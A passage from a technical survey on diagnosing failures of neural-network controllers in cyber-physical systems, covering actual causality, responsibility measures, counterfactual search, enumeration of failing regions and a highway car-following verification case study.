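2. There is another value x′ for X, and a set W of other variables held at the values w they actually had, such that φ would not have happened. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
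3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

X can be a set of variables, as in the crash from 2 m, where the cause is the velocity and the delay together. The third condition excludes irrelevant variables from X. Without it, if dropping a lit match caused a fire, dropping the match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

Holding some variables fixed addresses another weakness of the but-for test. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so under the but-for test her throw was not a cause. Halpern adds variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit, and the definition lets us hold that fact fixed while removing Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's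 was not, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws. A vehicle with a backup controller could produce the same pattern if the main controller steers into a wall and the backup would otherwise have taken over and done the same.

The definition has changed several times. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) uses an earlier version, in which lightning and the arsonist are each a cause of the fire because the fire depends on either one if we imagine the other absent. The 2015 version no longer permits imagined cases of this kind, so each is "part of a cause" instead. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful, which seems a fair standard for debugging too.

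### Turning a crash into a causal model

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. Each obstacle is a variable, set to 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if it has been removed. An outcome variable, O, is 1 if the run ends in the same failure as the original run. The simulator computes O for any selection of obstacles, so nobody has to write equations for the network, and the method also works for components that the developer cannot inspect.

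Elimelech and colleagues treat two crashes as the same failure if the car hits the same obstacle. Counting any crash as the same failure would be too loose. If the developer removes an obstacle, the car may get past the place where it first crashed and hit something further on, which would produce an explanation of the wrong crash. Requiring whole trajectories to match would be too strict, because removing almost anything shifts the car's path slightly, so no two runs would match.

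The explanations also include only obstacles that the car's sensor detected. An obstacle beyond the crash site cannot have contributed, because the car never got that far. It stays in the simulation, though, because the car may reach it once the developer removes something else.

### Reproducing a crash and avoiding it

Let u₀ be the empty track and u₁ the original scene with every obstacle in place. Yaacov and colleagues define two kinds of explanation:

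- A set S of obstacles is a sufficient explanation if adding S to the empty track reproduces the crash, (M, u₀) ⊨ [S ← 1](O = 1), and no smaller subset of S does so.
- A set N of obstacles is a necessary explanation if removing N from the original scene changes the outcome, (M, u₁) ⊨ [N ← 0](O = 0), and no smaller subset of N does so.

In their main example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track, so they form a sufficient explanation. Removing obstacle 3 alone changes nothing, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also a sufficient explanation. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent the crash, so those two form a necessary explanation. On their own, they do not reproduce it. (Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent this crash, but only because there would be nothing left to hit.)

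A failure can therefore have several correct explanations, and a developer who stops at the first may repair the wrong thing. The developer also can't work out the necessary explanations from a few sufficient ones. Obstacle 5 is in both of the sets above, so removing it alone might prevent the failure, unless there is a third sufficient set without it. Only another simulation can show whether there is.

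The word "sufficient" is also stronger than the definition, which only requires that obstacles 3, 5 and 6 cause the crash when nothing else is on the track. Another obstacle might make the car steer away from the crash. In one scene in Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, the only sufficient explanation is obstacles 7, 8 and 9. Yet removing obstacle 0 alone, or obstacle 5 alone, prevents the crash while 7, 8 and 9 are still there. Presumably obstacles 0 and 5 keep the car on a path that the remaining obstacles would otherwise have changed.

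Sufficient explanations are most useful for making new tests. The developer keeps the obstacles in the explanation where they are and varies the others to collect more crashes of the same type, which helps when crashes are rare. The car won't crash in some of the new scenes, for the reason just given, so the developer has to run each one. Necessary explanations are more useful for finding what would have to change for the car to avoid crashing.

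O is 0 whenever the run does not end in the same failure, even if the car hits a different obstacle. A developer who wants an example of safe driving should therefore check that the car reached the end of the track.

### Searching with a degree of responsibility

With 19 obstacles there are 524,288 possible subsets to remove. Trying them in order of size, starting with single obstacles, is certain to find a smallest necessary explanation, but it may take thousands of simulations. Yaacov and colleagues shorten the search by first estimating which obstacles are likely to matter. They define an obstacle's degree of responsibility as 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. In the example above, obstacles 1 and 3 have responsibility 1/2. Their algorithm works as follows:

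1. Run the crash scene and list the obstacles that the car observed and that the developer is willing to move.
2. Remove a random selection of them and run the scene again. Repeat this a fixed number of times (50 in the main tests).
3. Keep the selections whose removal changed the outcome, and discard any that contain a smaller selection on the list.
4. Give each obstacle a score of one divided by the size of the smallest remaining selection that contains it, or zero if there is none.
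5. Sort the obstacles by score. Remove the first, then the first two, then the first three, until the outcome changes.
6. Search within that group for a smaller set that still changes the outcome.

Suppose that, in the same example, removing obstacles 1, 3 and 4 prevents the crash, and so does removing 1, 3, 4 and 7. The algorithm discards the second selection because it contains the first, and gives obstacles 1, 3 and 4 a score of 1/3 each. If it then removes them in the order 4, 1, 3, the outcome changes after the third removal. In the last step, the algorithm tries the subsets of these three and finds that removing 1 and 3 is enough. The score of 1/3 was too low for obstacles 1 and 3 and, if obstacle 4 does not matter, too high for obstacle 4, but the answer is still right. Bad estimates only make the search longer, because in the worst case the algorithm keeps going until it has removed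 every obstacle.

This guarantee assumes that removing everything prevents the crash. In the tests, Yaacov and colleagues did not let the algorithm remove the obstacle that the car hit, because that would be a trivial answer. So if the car cannot get past that obstacle even when there are no others on the track, there is no cause for the search to find.

They tested the algorithm in two driving simulators, LiteRacer and the more realistic MetaDrive, each with its standard neural controller. There were 15 track configurations with 100 failing scenes each, 20 for every number of obstacles from 15 to 19. The guided search needed fewer simulation runs than exhaustive search in all 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, but the saving varied a lot:

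| Track | Obstacles | Exhaustive search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, sine-shaped, short and narrow | 15 | 442 | 161 |
| The same track | 19 | 2,816 | 2,076 |
| LiteRacer, straight and curved segments, long and narrow | 18 | 447 | 97 |
| MetaDrive, curve | 19 | 340 | 324 |

The 50 sampling runs are always required, and on some MetaDrive tracks the ranking they produced hardly justified them. The saving matters more when the simulator is slow. If one run took five minutes, the difference between 442 and 161 runs would be almost a day. In LiteRacer, 400 runs on that track took about 11 minutes, so a developer could use exhaustive search and be guaranteed the smallest answer.

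The exhaustive search figures also suggest that these crashes often involve several obstacles. With 14 removable obstacles, there are only 14 single removals and 91 pairs, so a search that takes 442 runs must often have gone on to sets of three or more. In those scenes, testing obstacles one by one would not have identified any of them as a cause.

Elimelech and colleagues had earlier used a similar algorithm to find sufficient explanations for 32 crashes on a single LiteRacer track. Typically, two or three obstacles were enough to reproduce a crash. For scenes with 15 obstacles, exhaustive search took a median of 1,152 runs, while guided search took 399 with 200 samples. With only 100 samples, guided search took 1,261, because the poorer ranking left more work for the last step. For six obstacles, exhaustive search took 64 runs, while the guided version that needed the fewest runs took 137.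 Skipping the last step reduced the search to 109 runs for 15 obstacles, but the median explanation then contained 9.5 of the 15, too many to be of much use to a developer.

### Finding a nearby run that passes

Removing an obstacle is a drastic change, and a developer often learns more from a counterfactual, a scene that is almost identical to the failing one but lets the car get through. To produce counterfactuals, Yaacov and colleagues use a third of their simulation runs to find necessary explanations. In the rest, they randomly move only the obstacles in those explanations. Of the scenes that avoid the failure, they keep the one closest to the original.

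They compared this with two other methods, allowing 400 runs for each. The first, DeCaF, learns a model of the system's behaviour from passing and failing examples and uses it to look for a passing scene close to the failing one. The second moves obstacles at random.

In LiteRacer, random search and the method based on necessary explanations both avoided the original failure every time, while DeCaF sometimes failed to. In MetaDrive, no method always succeeded, but the one based on necessary explanations had the highest success rate in every setting.

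The methods differed more clearly in how close their counterfactuals were to the original scene. On the short, narrow, sine-shaped track with 15 obstacles, the average distance was 0.25 for necessary explanations, 0.38 for DeCaF and 0.58 for random search. Necessary explanations beat DeCaF in 74 of the 75 settings. These averages exclude any scene in which at least one method failed, so they are weak evidence about the hardest cases. At smaller budgets, DeCaF did about as well. DeCaF was also slower, taking 18 minutes on this track, compared with 11 for each of the others.

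A short distance between the passing and failing scenes matters because every unnecessary change gives the developer a false lead. If only two obstacles are in different positions, the developer has two things to look at. Random search may move ten obstacles, eight of which had nothing to do with the crash.

### When a small shift is enough

A model in which obstacles are either present or absent treats all removals alike. In the scene with obstacles 7, 8 and 9, removing any one of five obstacles prevents the crash, so all five have responsibility 1. The ranking therefore doesn't separate the three that reproduce the crash from obstacles 0 and 5.

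Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues replace presence and absence with each obstacle's position on the track. They define distance-weighted responsibility as 1/(1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest change that involves the obstacle and alters the outcome. From 200 samples, they estimated the following values:

| Obstacle | 0 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility by removal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
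| Distance-weighted responsibility | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The three obstacles that reproduce the crash now come first. A value of 0.90 corresponds to a change of about 0.11, and 0.36 to a change of about 1.78. Shifting obstacle 8 slightly changes the outcome, which suggests that the controller only just failed there. A narrow failure like this probably needs a different repair from a crash that happens wherever the obstacle stands.

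In tests on the same two simulators with 10 to 14 obstacles, the new ranking led to a sufficient explanation in fewer runs than the old one. It also did better at finding all the explanations of a crash. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues computed every sufficient explanation for each scene, then added obstacles in ranked order and measured the fraction of explanations contained in the set at each step. On the short, narrow, sine-shaped track with 12 obstacles, the average fraction over the whole ranking was 0.10 for the old ranking and 0.45 for the new one. On a straight MetaDrive track with 10 obstacles, the two rankings tied at 0.41.

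### Systems with an explicit model

The methods so far need only a simulator. If developers also have the source code or a model that lists the system's states and steps, they can search for a nearby passing run by logic instead of sampling. Groce, Chaki and colleagues did this for C programs in *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics*. A model checker turns the program into a formula whose solutions are failing runs, then finds one solution. A second tool builds a formula for the passing runs and finds the solution closest to the failing run. It then lists the differences between the two runs and removes those irrelevant to the error.

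Groce and colleagues take their definition of a cause from the philosopher David Lewis. A failure e depends on a condition c in run a if some run b with neither c nor e is closer to a than every run b′ that has e but not c. In symbols, this is d(a, b) < d(a, b′), where d is the distance between two runs. Lewis compared possible worlds, and critics objected that nobody can measure how similar two worlds are. Groce and colleagues point out that program runs are easier to compare, and that a passing run is as real as a failing one.

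One example is a short program that finds the smallest and largest of three numbers. It starts by setting both `least` and `most` to the first number. If `least` is greater than the second number, the program should lower `least`, but it mistakenly changes `most` instead. With the inputs 2, 1 and 2, it ends with `least` = 2 and `most` = 1, so the smallest number is greater than the largest. Changing the second input to 2 gives a passing run that skips the faulty line, so comparing the two runs leads straight to the mistake.

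But changing the third input to 1 also gives a passing run. The program still executes the faulty line, and a later, correct line lowers `least` to 1 and hides the error. Each passing run differs from the failing one in one input, one branch and one final value, so counting differences is not enough to choose between them. Groce and colleagues accept that users sometimes have to add assumptions to rule out unhelpful runs, because there is no objective standard for which passing run a person would find informative. Only one of their examples needed an assumption that they could not automate.

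The distance between runs can be measured in several ways, and *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* finds that the choice heavily influences what counts as a cause. Suppose a car holds its speed for three steps, brakes for two and crashes. In one passing run, it starts braking a step earlier. In another, it holds its speed for three steps and then steers away for two. The first passing run differs from the crash in one step and the second in two, so the first is closer under the Hamming distance, which counts differing steps. This suggests that the car braked too late. Under the prefix distance, a run is closer the longer it matches the crash before diverging. The second run is then closer, which suggests that the car should have steered. Both diagnoses are true, and a developer may well want to see both.

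#### Sharing out responsibility among states

*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) looks for the states at which a different choice would have helped. It keeps the system's steps on the failing run unchanged, except at some states given to an imaginary player, who may choose different steps there to avoid the failure. A state bears responsibility if adding it to some set of the player's states turns a losing position into a winning one.

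The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among team members, can measure each state's responsibility for the failure. One way to calculate it is to hand over control of the states one at a time, in every possible order, and note which state makes the failure avoidable each time. A state's responsibility is the share of orders in which that state makes the failure avoidable.

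In one example, controlling either state s₂ or state s₃ alone is enough to avoid the failure, while states s₆ and s₈ are enough only together. The four states can be ordered in 24 ways. State s₆ is decisive only when s₈ comes first and s₆ second, with the other two in either order, so its share is 2/24 = 1/12. State s₈ has the same share, and s₂ and s₃ split the rest equally, with 5/12 each.

The 1/k measure would give s₂ and s₃ a responsibility of 1 and the other two 1/2. Baier and colleagues object that this measure depends only on the smallest set in which a state makes a difference. A state that matters in one set of three can then outrank a state that matters in hundreds of sets of four. The Shapley value counts all of these sets, but its shares always add up to 1 if the failure was avoidable. The toy car's two faults would therefore get 1/2 each from both starting points, although fixing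 one is enough from 2.6 m but not from 2 m. This makes 1/k more useful for working out how many things to fix.

In one case study, Baier and colleagues applied the method to a model of a medical laboratory where ten centrifuges sort samples into clean and infected. A model checker had found that the laboratory could report more clean samples than it had received. The model has hundreds of lines of code and about 1.7 million states, too many to inspect by hand. Grouping the states by component left 53 candidates, and calculating their responsibilities took under 30 seconds. Centrifuge 5 and the scheduler got 1/2 each, and all the others got zero. The code for centrifuge 5 contained "≤" where it should have had "=", so the centrifuge could stop a test before the full three minutes were up.

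The scheduler had no bug, but it shared the responsibility because it could have avoided the failure by never sending a sample to centrifuge 5. Both answers are correct, since one leads to a repair and the other to a workaround. A person still had to read the code to tell which was which.

#### Reasons that hold whatever else happens

*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) covers systems that respond to inputs step by step without ever stopping. It defines a sufficient reason as a set of inputs at particular times such that every run with those inputs at those times has the same failure. This is stricter than the definition for obstacles, because the remaining inputs can take any value.

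In one example, an unfair arbiter gives two users access to a resource. Once user 1 has made a request, user 2 never gets access again. The specification requires that user 2 gets access at some point, and in the failing run both users make a request at every step. User 1's request at the first step is by itself a sufficient reason for the failure, so the developer can ignore the endless requests after it.

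Suppose instead that the specification is that user 1 never gets access. The same run breaks it, but each request by user 1 is now a sufficient reason on its own, so the failure has infinitely many correct explanations. A passing run has to leave out all of those requests. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe prove that, in general, the closest passing runs must change at least one event in every minimal sufficient reason. This need not be true under the looser definition for obstacles. In the earlier scene, removing obstacle 0 prevented the crash without changing anything in the only sufficient explanation.

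Sufficient reasons can also differ from actual causes. In the broken bottle example, "Suzy throws" and "Billy throws" are both minimal sufficient reasons, but only Suzy's throw is an actual cause. An accident investigator needs to know whose rock broke the bottle, but someone who wants to break another one needs to know that either throw will do.

For the second specification, the infinitely many reasons can be summarized as "user 1 makes a request at some point". Frenkel and Rutman Moshe show that there is always exactly one most general summary of this kind, and how to compute it. It is the same for every run that shows the failure, so it describes the failures as a group and doesn't identify what happened in this run.

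### What the developer decides before the search starts

All these methods can only identify causes that someone has made into variables. Elimelech and colleagues distinguish between elements of a scene, such as obstacles, which a developer can remove, and parameters, such as the shape of the track, which every scene must have. They keep the parameters fixed because changing the track arguably changes the type of failure. Every explanation therefore assumes the original track shape, and if the real difficulty is a tight bend, the search will still return a list of obstacles. Fixing the track is reasonable for explaining one crash, but someone should also try the same obstacles on a gentler bend to see whether the bend matters.

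Removing an element also requires a "neutral" value to put in its place. For an obstacle, this is its absence. For a pixel, Elimelech and colleagues give black as an example, but a network may well treat a black patch as an object. Many of a controller's inputs have no obvious neutral value. For example, a distance reading of zero means a collision is happening, and a very large one means the road is clear.

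The choice of neutral value can change the explanation, as the toy car shows. The crash from 2 m had two joint causes, the velocity and the delay, because the corrected velocity was −3 m/s. If the developer had chosen 0 m/s as the neutral value, the car would have stayed at 2 m however long the computer stalled, and the velocity would have been the only cause, with responsibility 1. Neither answer is a mistake, and *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) makes the general point that one event may be a cause of another in one causal model but not in a second. It is therefore worth repeating the search with a different neutral value, for example by moving an obstacle to the side of the road instead of deleting it. If the explanation changes, it depends partly on the developer's choice, which the developer should record with the result.

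In the obstacle studies, the controller is not a variable. An answer such as "obstacles 1 and 3" identifies the situation that the network could not handle, and nobody can remove those obstacles from real roads. The answer does not explain why the network failed, and one crash rarely provides enough evidence to tell. If the training lacked such situations, similar crashes should occur wherever two obstacles are arranged this way.

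## Describing all the failures and tracing them to training

To find out whether a controller fails in many similar situations, developers need the failing set, meaning all the states or test inputs at which the check fails. If they can inspect the network, they can sometimes compute this set exactly. Otherwise, they can approximate it with rules, group known failures, or plot what the controller does.

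### Why one counterexample can mislead

The toy network that always outputs −5 m/s fails at every position up to 2.5 m, but a verifier may return only the counterexample p = 2 m. If a developer then trains the network to slow down at 2 m, it may slow down only between 1.9 and 2.1 m. The next counterexample will be at 1.8 m, and the developer will have to retrain the network again.

Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, measured how much work this cycle takes. They trained small networks that give each state x a number V(x), where V(x) ≤ 0 means the system will stay safe from x onwards. For that guarantee to hold, every state with V(x) ≤ 0 must be safe now and lead to another such state. A state that breaks either condition is a counterexample. An existing training method finds counterexamples one at a time by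 adjusting a state until a condition fails. Clement and colleagues instead estimated whole failing regions and trained on samples from them.

On a robot arm with six state variables, the networks trained on single counterexamples recognised 49% of the truly safe states, and those trained on regions recognised 70%. Training on regions also cut the average time from 7,955 to 1,732 seconds. On a model racing car, the older method produced no proof within 150 minutes, while the new one produced one in about 29. For a pole balanced on a cart, the new method was four times as fast, but the certified region was no larger. These are averages over only three training runs, and the times varied widely. A person who studies one counterexample at a time would probably have the same trouble as the learning algorithm did here.

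### Enumerating every failing region

Many controllers are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed choice of which units output zero, the network is a linear formula, and a verifier can find the unsafe inputs by solving inequalities.

Suppose the toy car has a network with two such units:

v = −4 · max(0, p − 1) + 4 · max(0, p − 3)

With T = 0.5 seconds, the rule is p + 0.5v > 0. There are three cases:

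- Up to 1 m, both units are at zero and the car stands still, which is safe.
- From 1 to 3 m, v = −4(p − 1). The rule becomes 2 − p > 0, which fails from 2 m upwards.
- Above 3 m, v = −8. The rule becomes p − 4 > 0, which fails up to 4 m.

The verifier reports two failing regions, one from 2 to 3 m and one from 3 to 4 m. A person would see a single fault, that the car drives too fast between 2 and 4 m. The number of regions is therefore a poor guide to the number of faults, because it depends on how finely the units divide the inputs.

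NCubeV, the verifier in the highway study, works in this way. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) explains how it handles curved boundaries, which arise because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. NCubeV first replaces each curve with straight lines and finds the regions that seem to fail. A second solver then checks each region against the exact curve and discards the spurious ones. This second check is manageable because the network is linear within each region, so the solver deals only with the network's few inputs, not all its units.

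Teuber and colleagues applied the tool to eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is in level flight. They proved two safe, with some advisories excluded, and found between 5,259 and 49,428 failing regions in each of the others. In one failing case, the network told the pilot to climb and then to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later. Listing all of a network's failing regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours, but the first counterexample appeared after 2 to 83 minutes, so a developer who only wants to know whether the network fails can stop much earlier.

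Such a list is exact within the model, so its fidelity depends only on the model and the specification. But it is hard to compute for large networks, because a network with N units can have up to 2ᴺ combinations of active and inactive units. The aircraft networks, with 270 units each, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified. Better software is unlikely to remove this limit, because the problem is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

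### Covering most of the failures with boxes

A developer may be happy to miss some failures if the description is short. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, describe a set of inputs with boxes, each of which gives a range for every input, such as "speed between 20 and 25 m/s and gap between 10 and 30 m". Their method, RF-ProVe, finds the boxes as follows:

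1. Draw 20,000 random inputs and run the network on each to see whether it gives the output of interest, for example an unsafe action.
2. Fit many small decision trees to the results. Each tree splits the inputs by yes-or-no questions about one variable at a time, so every branch ends in a box.
3. Keep the boxes in which every sampled input gave that output.
4. Draw n new inputs from any box that holds too few samples, and discard the box if one of them gives a different output.

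The fourth step guards against boxes that look uniform only because few samples fell inside them. The required number of samples per box is n = ln δ / ln R, where R is the share of the box that should give the output and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. For R = 99.5% and δ = 0.1%, n is 1,379. If less than 99.5% of the box gave the output, the chance of drawing 1,379 matching inputs in a row would be below 0.1%. This risk applies to each box, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of boxes.

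Two numbers measure how closely the boxes match the true region. Coverage is the share of the region that the boxes include, and error is the share of the boxes' contents that lies outside it. Marzari and colleagues compared RF-ProVe with an exact method and with the method of *PREMAP* (2024), which returns only boxes it has proved correct. They ran the comparison on aircraft networks similar to those above and on DubinsRejoin, a harder aerospace task.

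| Method | Aircraft: boxes, coverage, time | DubinsRejoin: boxes, coverage, time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 131, 100%, 6,352 s | Network too large |
| PREMAP | 15, 90.8%, 12.8 s | 1,002, 78.7%, 656 s |
| RF-ProVe | 15, 90.5%, 0.3 s | 136, 90.1%, 66 s |

RF-ProVe's error was 0.06% on the aircraft task and 0.3% on DubinsRejoin. Without the fourth step, the error on DubinsRejoin was 3.4%.

A small error is harmless if the developer wants to see where a network fails, but regions proved safe or unsafe are better for calculating how often it fails. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses regression trees to concentrate its splitting of the input space near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. It then adds up the probabilities of the regions proved safe and, separately, of those proved unsafe. If the system spends 95% of its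 time in regions proved safe and 2% in regions proved unsafe, the true failure rate lies between 2% and 5%. Such methods still become impractical as the number of inputs grows.

Boxes also fit some failures badly. Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance, so the boundary of a braking failure is a curve, which boxes can only approximate in steps. Clement and colleagues attribute the weak result on the cart and pole to this poor fit, since their boxes contained large areas that were no use for training.

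### Fitting rules to tests that passed and failed

If the developer cannot inspect the network, or the system is too complex to verify, they can still run tests and look for a pattern in the results. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, fit if-then rules to passing and failing tests. For an autopilot that should reach a set altitude within 500 seconds, they obtained this rule:

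The test fails if the pitch wheel is at −28 or lower and the throttle is at 0.1 or lower for the first 300 seconds.

According to the aircraft's handbook, the aircraft can climb only if the pilot sets the throttle high enough and keeps the nose from pointing down, so the autopilot is not at fault. The rule exposed a missing assumption about the pilot, which would have been hard to find from a single failing test with dozens of recorded values.

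The method needs inputs with known ranges and a score for how badly each test failed. To save time, Jodat and colleagues ran only some of the tests and used machine learning models to predict the results of others. On average, 72% of the tests that the rules marked as failing did fail, and the rules identified 88% of the failures. Such a rule can therefore suggest where to look, but some of the tests it covers may pass.

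*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) looks for conditions under which two driving systems behave differently. It allows at most 30 rules per run because longer lists are harder for people to understand. It assesses the rules by their prediction error and by how many of 1,967 known differences they cover.

Simple rules can be as accurate as complicated models. *How Execution Features Relate to Failures* (2025) compared several ways to separate failing from passing runs of ordinary software, and decision trees did at least as well as neural networks and large language models. It is less clear whether the same is true of vehicles, whose failures depend on continuous quantities. Debuggers for such systems have begun to infer the conditions under which a system works correctly again, rather than when it fails.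 DeCaF, described in *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026), does this in addition to searching for nearby passing scenes.

Fitted rules have two main weaknesses. First, fitting them requires enough failures, and if one run in 10,000 fails, a thousand random runs will probably contain none. Second, they record correlations, which may not be causes. If every night-time test happened to use a wet road, the rule might link the failures to darkness when the wet surface caused them. The developer can check this by running a few tests on dry roads at night.

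### Sorting failures into groups

Two crashes can start from very different positions and still unfold the same way. Clustering puts such runs in the same group, so a developer can study a few from each group.

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) did this for two neural controllers in highway-env, the simulator from the highway study. It first discarded collisions in which the other car behaved unreasonably, for example by cutting in too close for anyone to react. It then turned each remaining run into a sequence of events, such as "other car cuts in, other car slows down, collision". The distance between two runs was the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. Finally, it linked each run to its nearest neighbours and looked for tightly connected groups.

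This reduced about 200 distinct failures to about 12 patterns for each controller. In one pattern, the controller failed to brake when the car in front slowed down. In others, it changed lanes into a car beside it or cut in too close in front of another car.

The groups depend on the list of events, so a failure involving an unlisted event, such as a skid, would end up in the wrong group. Humeniuk and colleagues tuned the method until its groups matched the way people had sorted about 100 runs into seven groups, and then watched videos from the groups it found. That is a reasonable check, but it also means the groups partly reflect how the researchers already thought about failures. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) similarly compares its groups of robot failures with types defined by experts.

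Replaying a typical failure is a more direct test. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck by adding errors to its estimate of another vehicle's position. Ordinary random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. A reinforcement learning agent, rewarded for finding likely errors that lead to a crash, caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs.

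Warner and colleagues then summarised the error sequences from 300 failing runs with principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary. Clustering the results gave three groups. From each group they reconstructed a typical error sequence, which they call an "eigenfailure", and fed it back into the simulator. The reconstructed sequences caused collisions in every scenario tested, so the reconstruction had kept what mattered for the crash. But it left out a lot of detail, since the first three components explained only 40% of the variance.

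Clustering can describe only the failures a search has found. The reinforcement learning agent tended to find variations on a single pattern, and its error sequences included a shift to the right that was unnecessary for the crash and resulted from the search's reward. A second search method found more varied failures, but only nine collisions in 300 runs. Warner and colleagues attribute five of those to the planner, because in the other four the truck could no longer have braked in time.

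A group of similar crashes may also have several causes. The toy car with the badly wired sensor and the one with the badly designed training fail identically, so any clustering of the failures would put them together. *CorrectAD* (2025) has experts describe the cause of each sample failure, then groups the descriptions. The groups are based on causes, but only because people have already diagnosed the failures. Developers still do much of this diagnosis by hand, and *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) includes manual study of a vehicle's logs among the methods in use.

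### Plotting what the controller does

When only one or two quantities matter, a plot may be all the developer needs. For the toy car with two units, they would plot velocity against position and add the line v = −2p, the fastest safe approach when T is 0.5 seconds. The network's curve drops below this line at 2 m and returns above it at 4 m, which shows that the two failing regions are one fault. The plot also shows that from 1 m to 3 m the car's speed rises by 4 m/s for every metre, while the safe limit rises by only 2 m/s.

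A plot is exact at the points it includes, but a coarse grid can miss a narrow failing strip. With 100 values per variable, plotting two variables takes 10,000 runs of the network, and plotting four takes 100 million. In practice, developers plot two variables and fix the rest, so they see only a slice of the input space. The highway network, for example, receives the state of up to five cars. A plot of its actions against the gap and the controlled car's speed, with the front car fixed at 20 m/s, would not show failures that occur behind a car at 5 m/s. A developer can reduce the risk of missing failures by first enumerating the failing regions and then choosing slices that pass through them.

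### The highway study: from a proof about cars to a check on a network

In the proof by Prebet and colleagues for one car following another, the invariant requires that the cars are at least one car length L apart and would still be if both braked to a stop now:

x + v²/(2b) + L < x′ + v′²/(2b′)

Here x and v are the position and speed of the network's car, and x′ and v′ are those of the car in front. The network's car can always brake at a rate of at least b, and the front car can brake at up to b′.

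The check on the network is "invariant implies safe action", meaning that in every state that satisfies the invariant, the network must choose an action that preserves it until the next decision, at most T seconds later. Braking is always allowed. If the car holds its current speed, it travels another Tv metres before it can brake, so the condition must still hold with Tv added to the left side. If it accelerates at a rate a, the added term is (a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + Tv) metres, which is the distance travelled before the next decision plus the increase in stopping distance.

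For example, suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, T is 1 second, L is 5 m, a is 5 m/s² and the front car can brake at 5 m/s². The table gives the gap each action needs.

| | Own brakes at 5 m/s² | Own brakes at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Braking now prevents a crash | more than 5 m | more than 31.7 m |
| Holding speed is safe | more than 25 m | more than 51.7 m |
| Accelerating is safe | more than 50 m | more than 91.7 m |

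If the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s² and the network keeps the car's speed constant at a gap of 20 m, that state is a counterexample. The car can still avoid a crash, but after one more second it may be too late. At a gap of 4 m, the invariant is already false, so the check does not cover what the network does there.

Prebet and colleagues used KeYmaera X to prove that a simplified version of this check is equivalent to the full one. If a network passed, the car it controlled would never hit the car in front, however long the trip, provided the model's assumptions held.

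### A "brake" command that made the car accelerate

Before they could run the check, Prebet and colleagues found that the networks supplied with the case study did not control the car as its written specification described. According to the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the supplied configuration, the network's actions instead raised or lowered a target speed in steps of 5 m/s, and separate software adjusted the car's speed towards that target.

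Suppose the car is driving at 10 m/s and its target is 20 m/s. "Brake" lowers the target to 15 m/s. The car is still below its target, so it speeds up.

The proof did not apply to these networks because it relied on braking to slow the car down. Work on the network's weights would not have exposed the problem, since the fault arose after the network issued its command. Prebet and colleagues trained a new network that set the acceleration directly. Even this setting was easy to get wrong, because it takes a minimum and a maximum, and if someone enters a list of actions, the simulator uses the first two as the range. The list −5, 0 and 5 m/s² would give a range of −5 to 0, so the car could never accelerate.

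### What the first check found

NCubeV found 14,917 counterexample regions in this new network for the case of two cars. Prebet and colleagues started simulations from the representative state that came with each region. With the simulator's default traffic, they found 538 crashes, all of which braking would have prevented. With a front car that braked hard, they found 3,593 crashes.

Many counterexamples did not lead to crashes because the check allows for the worst case. In the example above, a network that holds its speed at 20 m breaks the rule, but it crashes only if the front car then brakes hard and the network keeps reacting too late. We also can't estimate a crash rate from these simulations, because each one started from a state chosen because the network makes a mistake there.

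When the car had weak brakes and was following a hard-braking car, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. This figure is closer to a crash rate, because Prebet and colleagues drew the starting states for these runs at random from those in which a crash was avoidable.

They repeated the test with the shield and with a runtime monitor derived from the same proof. The monitor replaced each unsafe action with a fixed fallback, while the shield used the safe action the network rated highest. Neither version crashed, and both raised the average reward, the simulator's score for good driving, from 5.44 to 16.47. Their driving differed slightly, since the shielded car held its speed in 6.3% of time steps and the monitored car never did.

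### Which causes the study established

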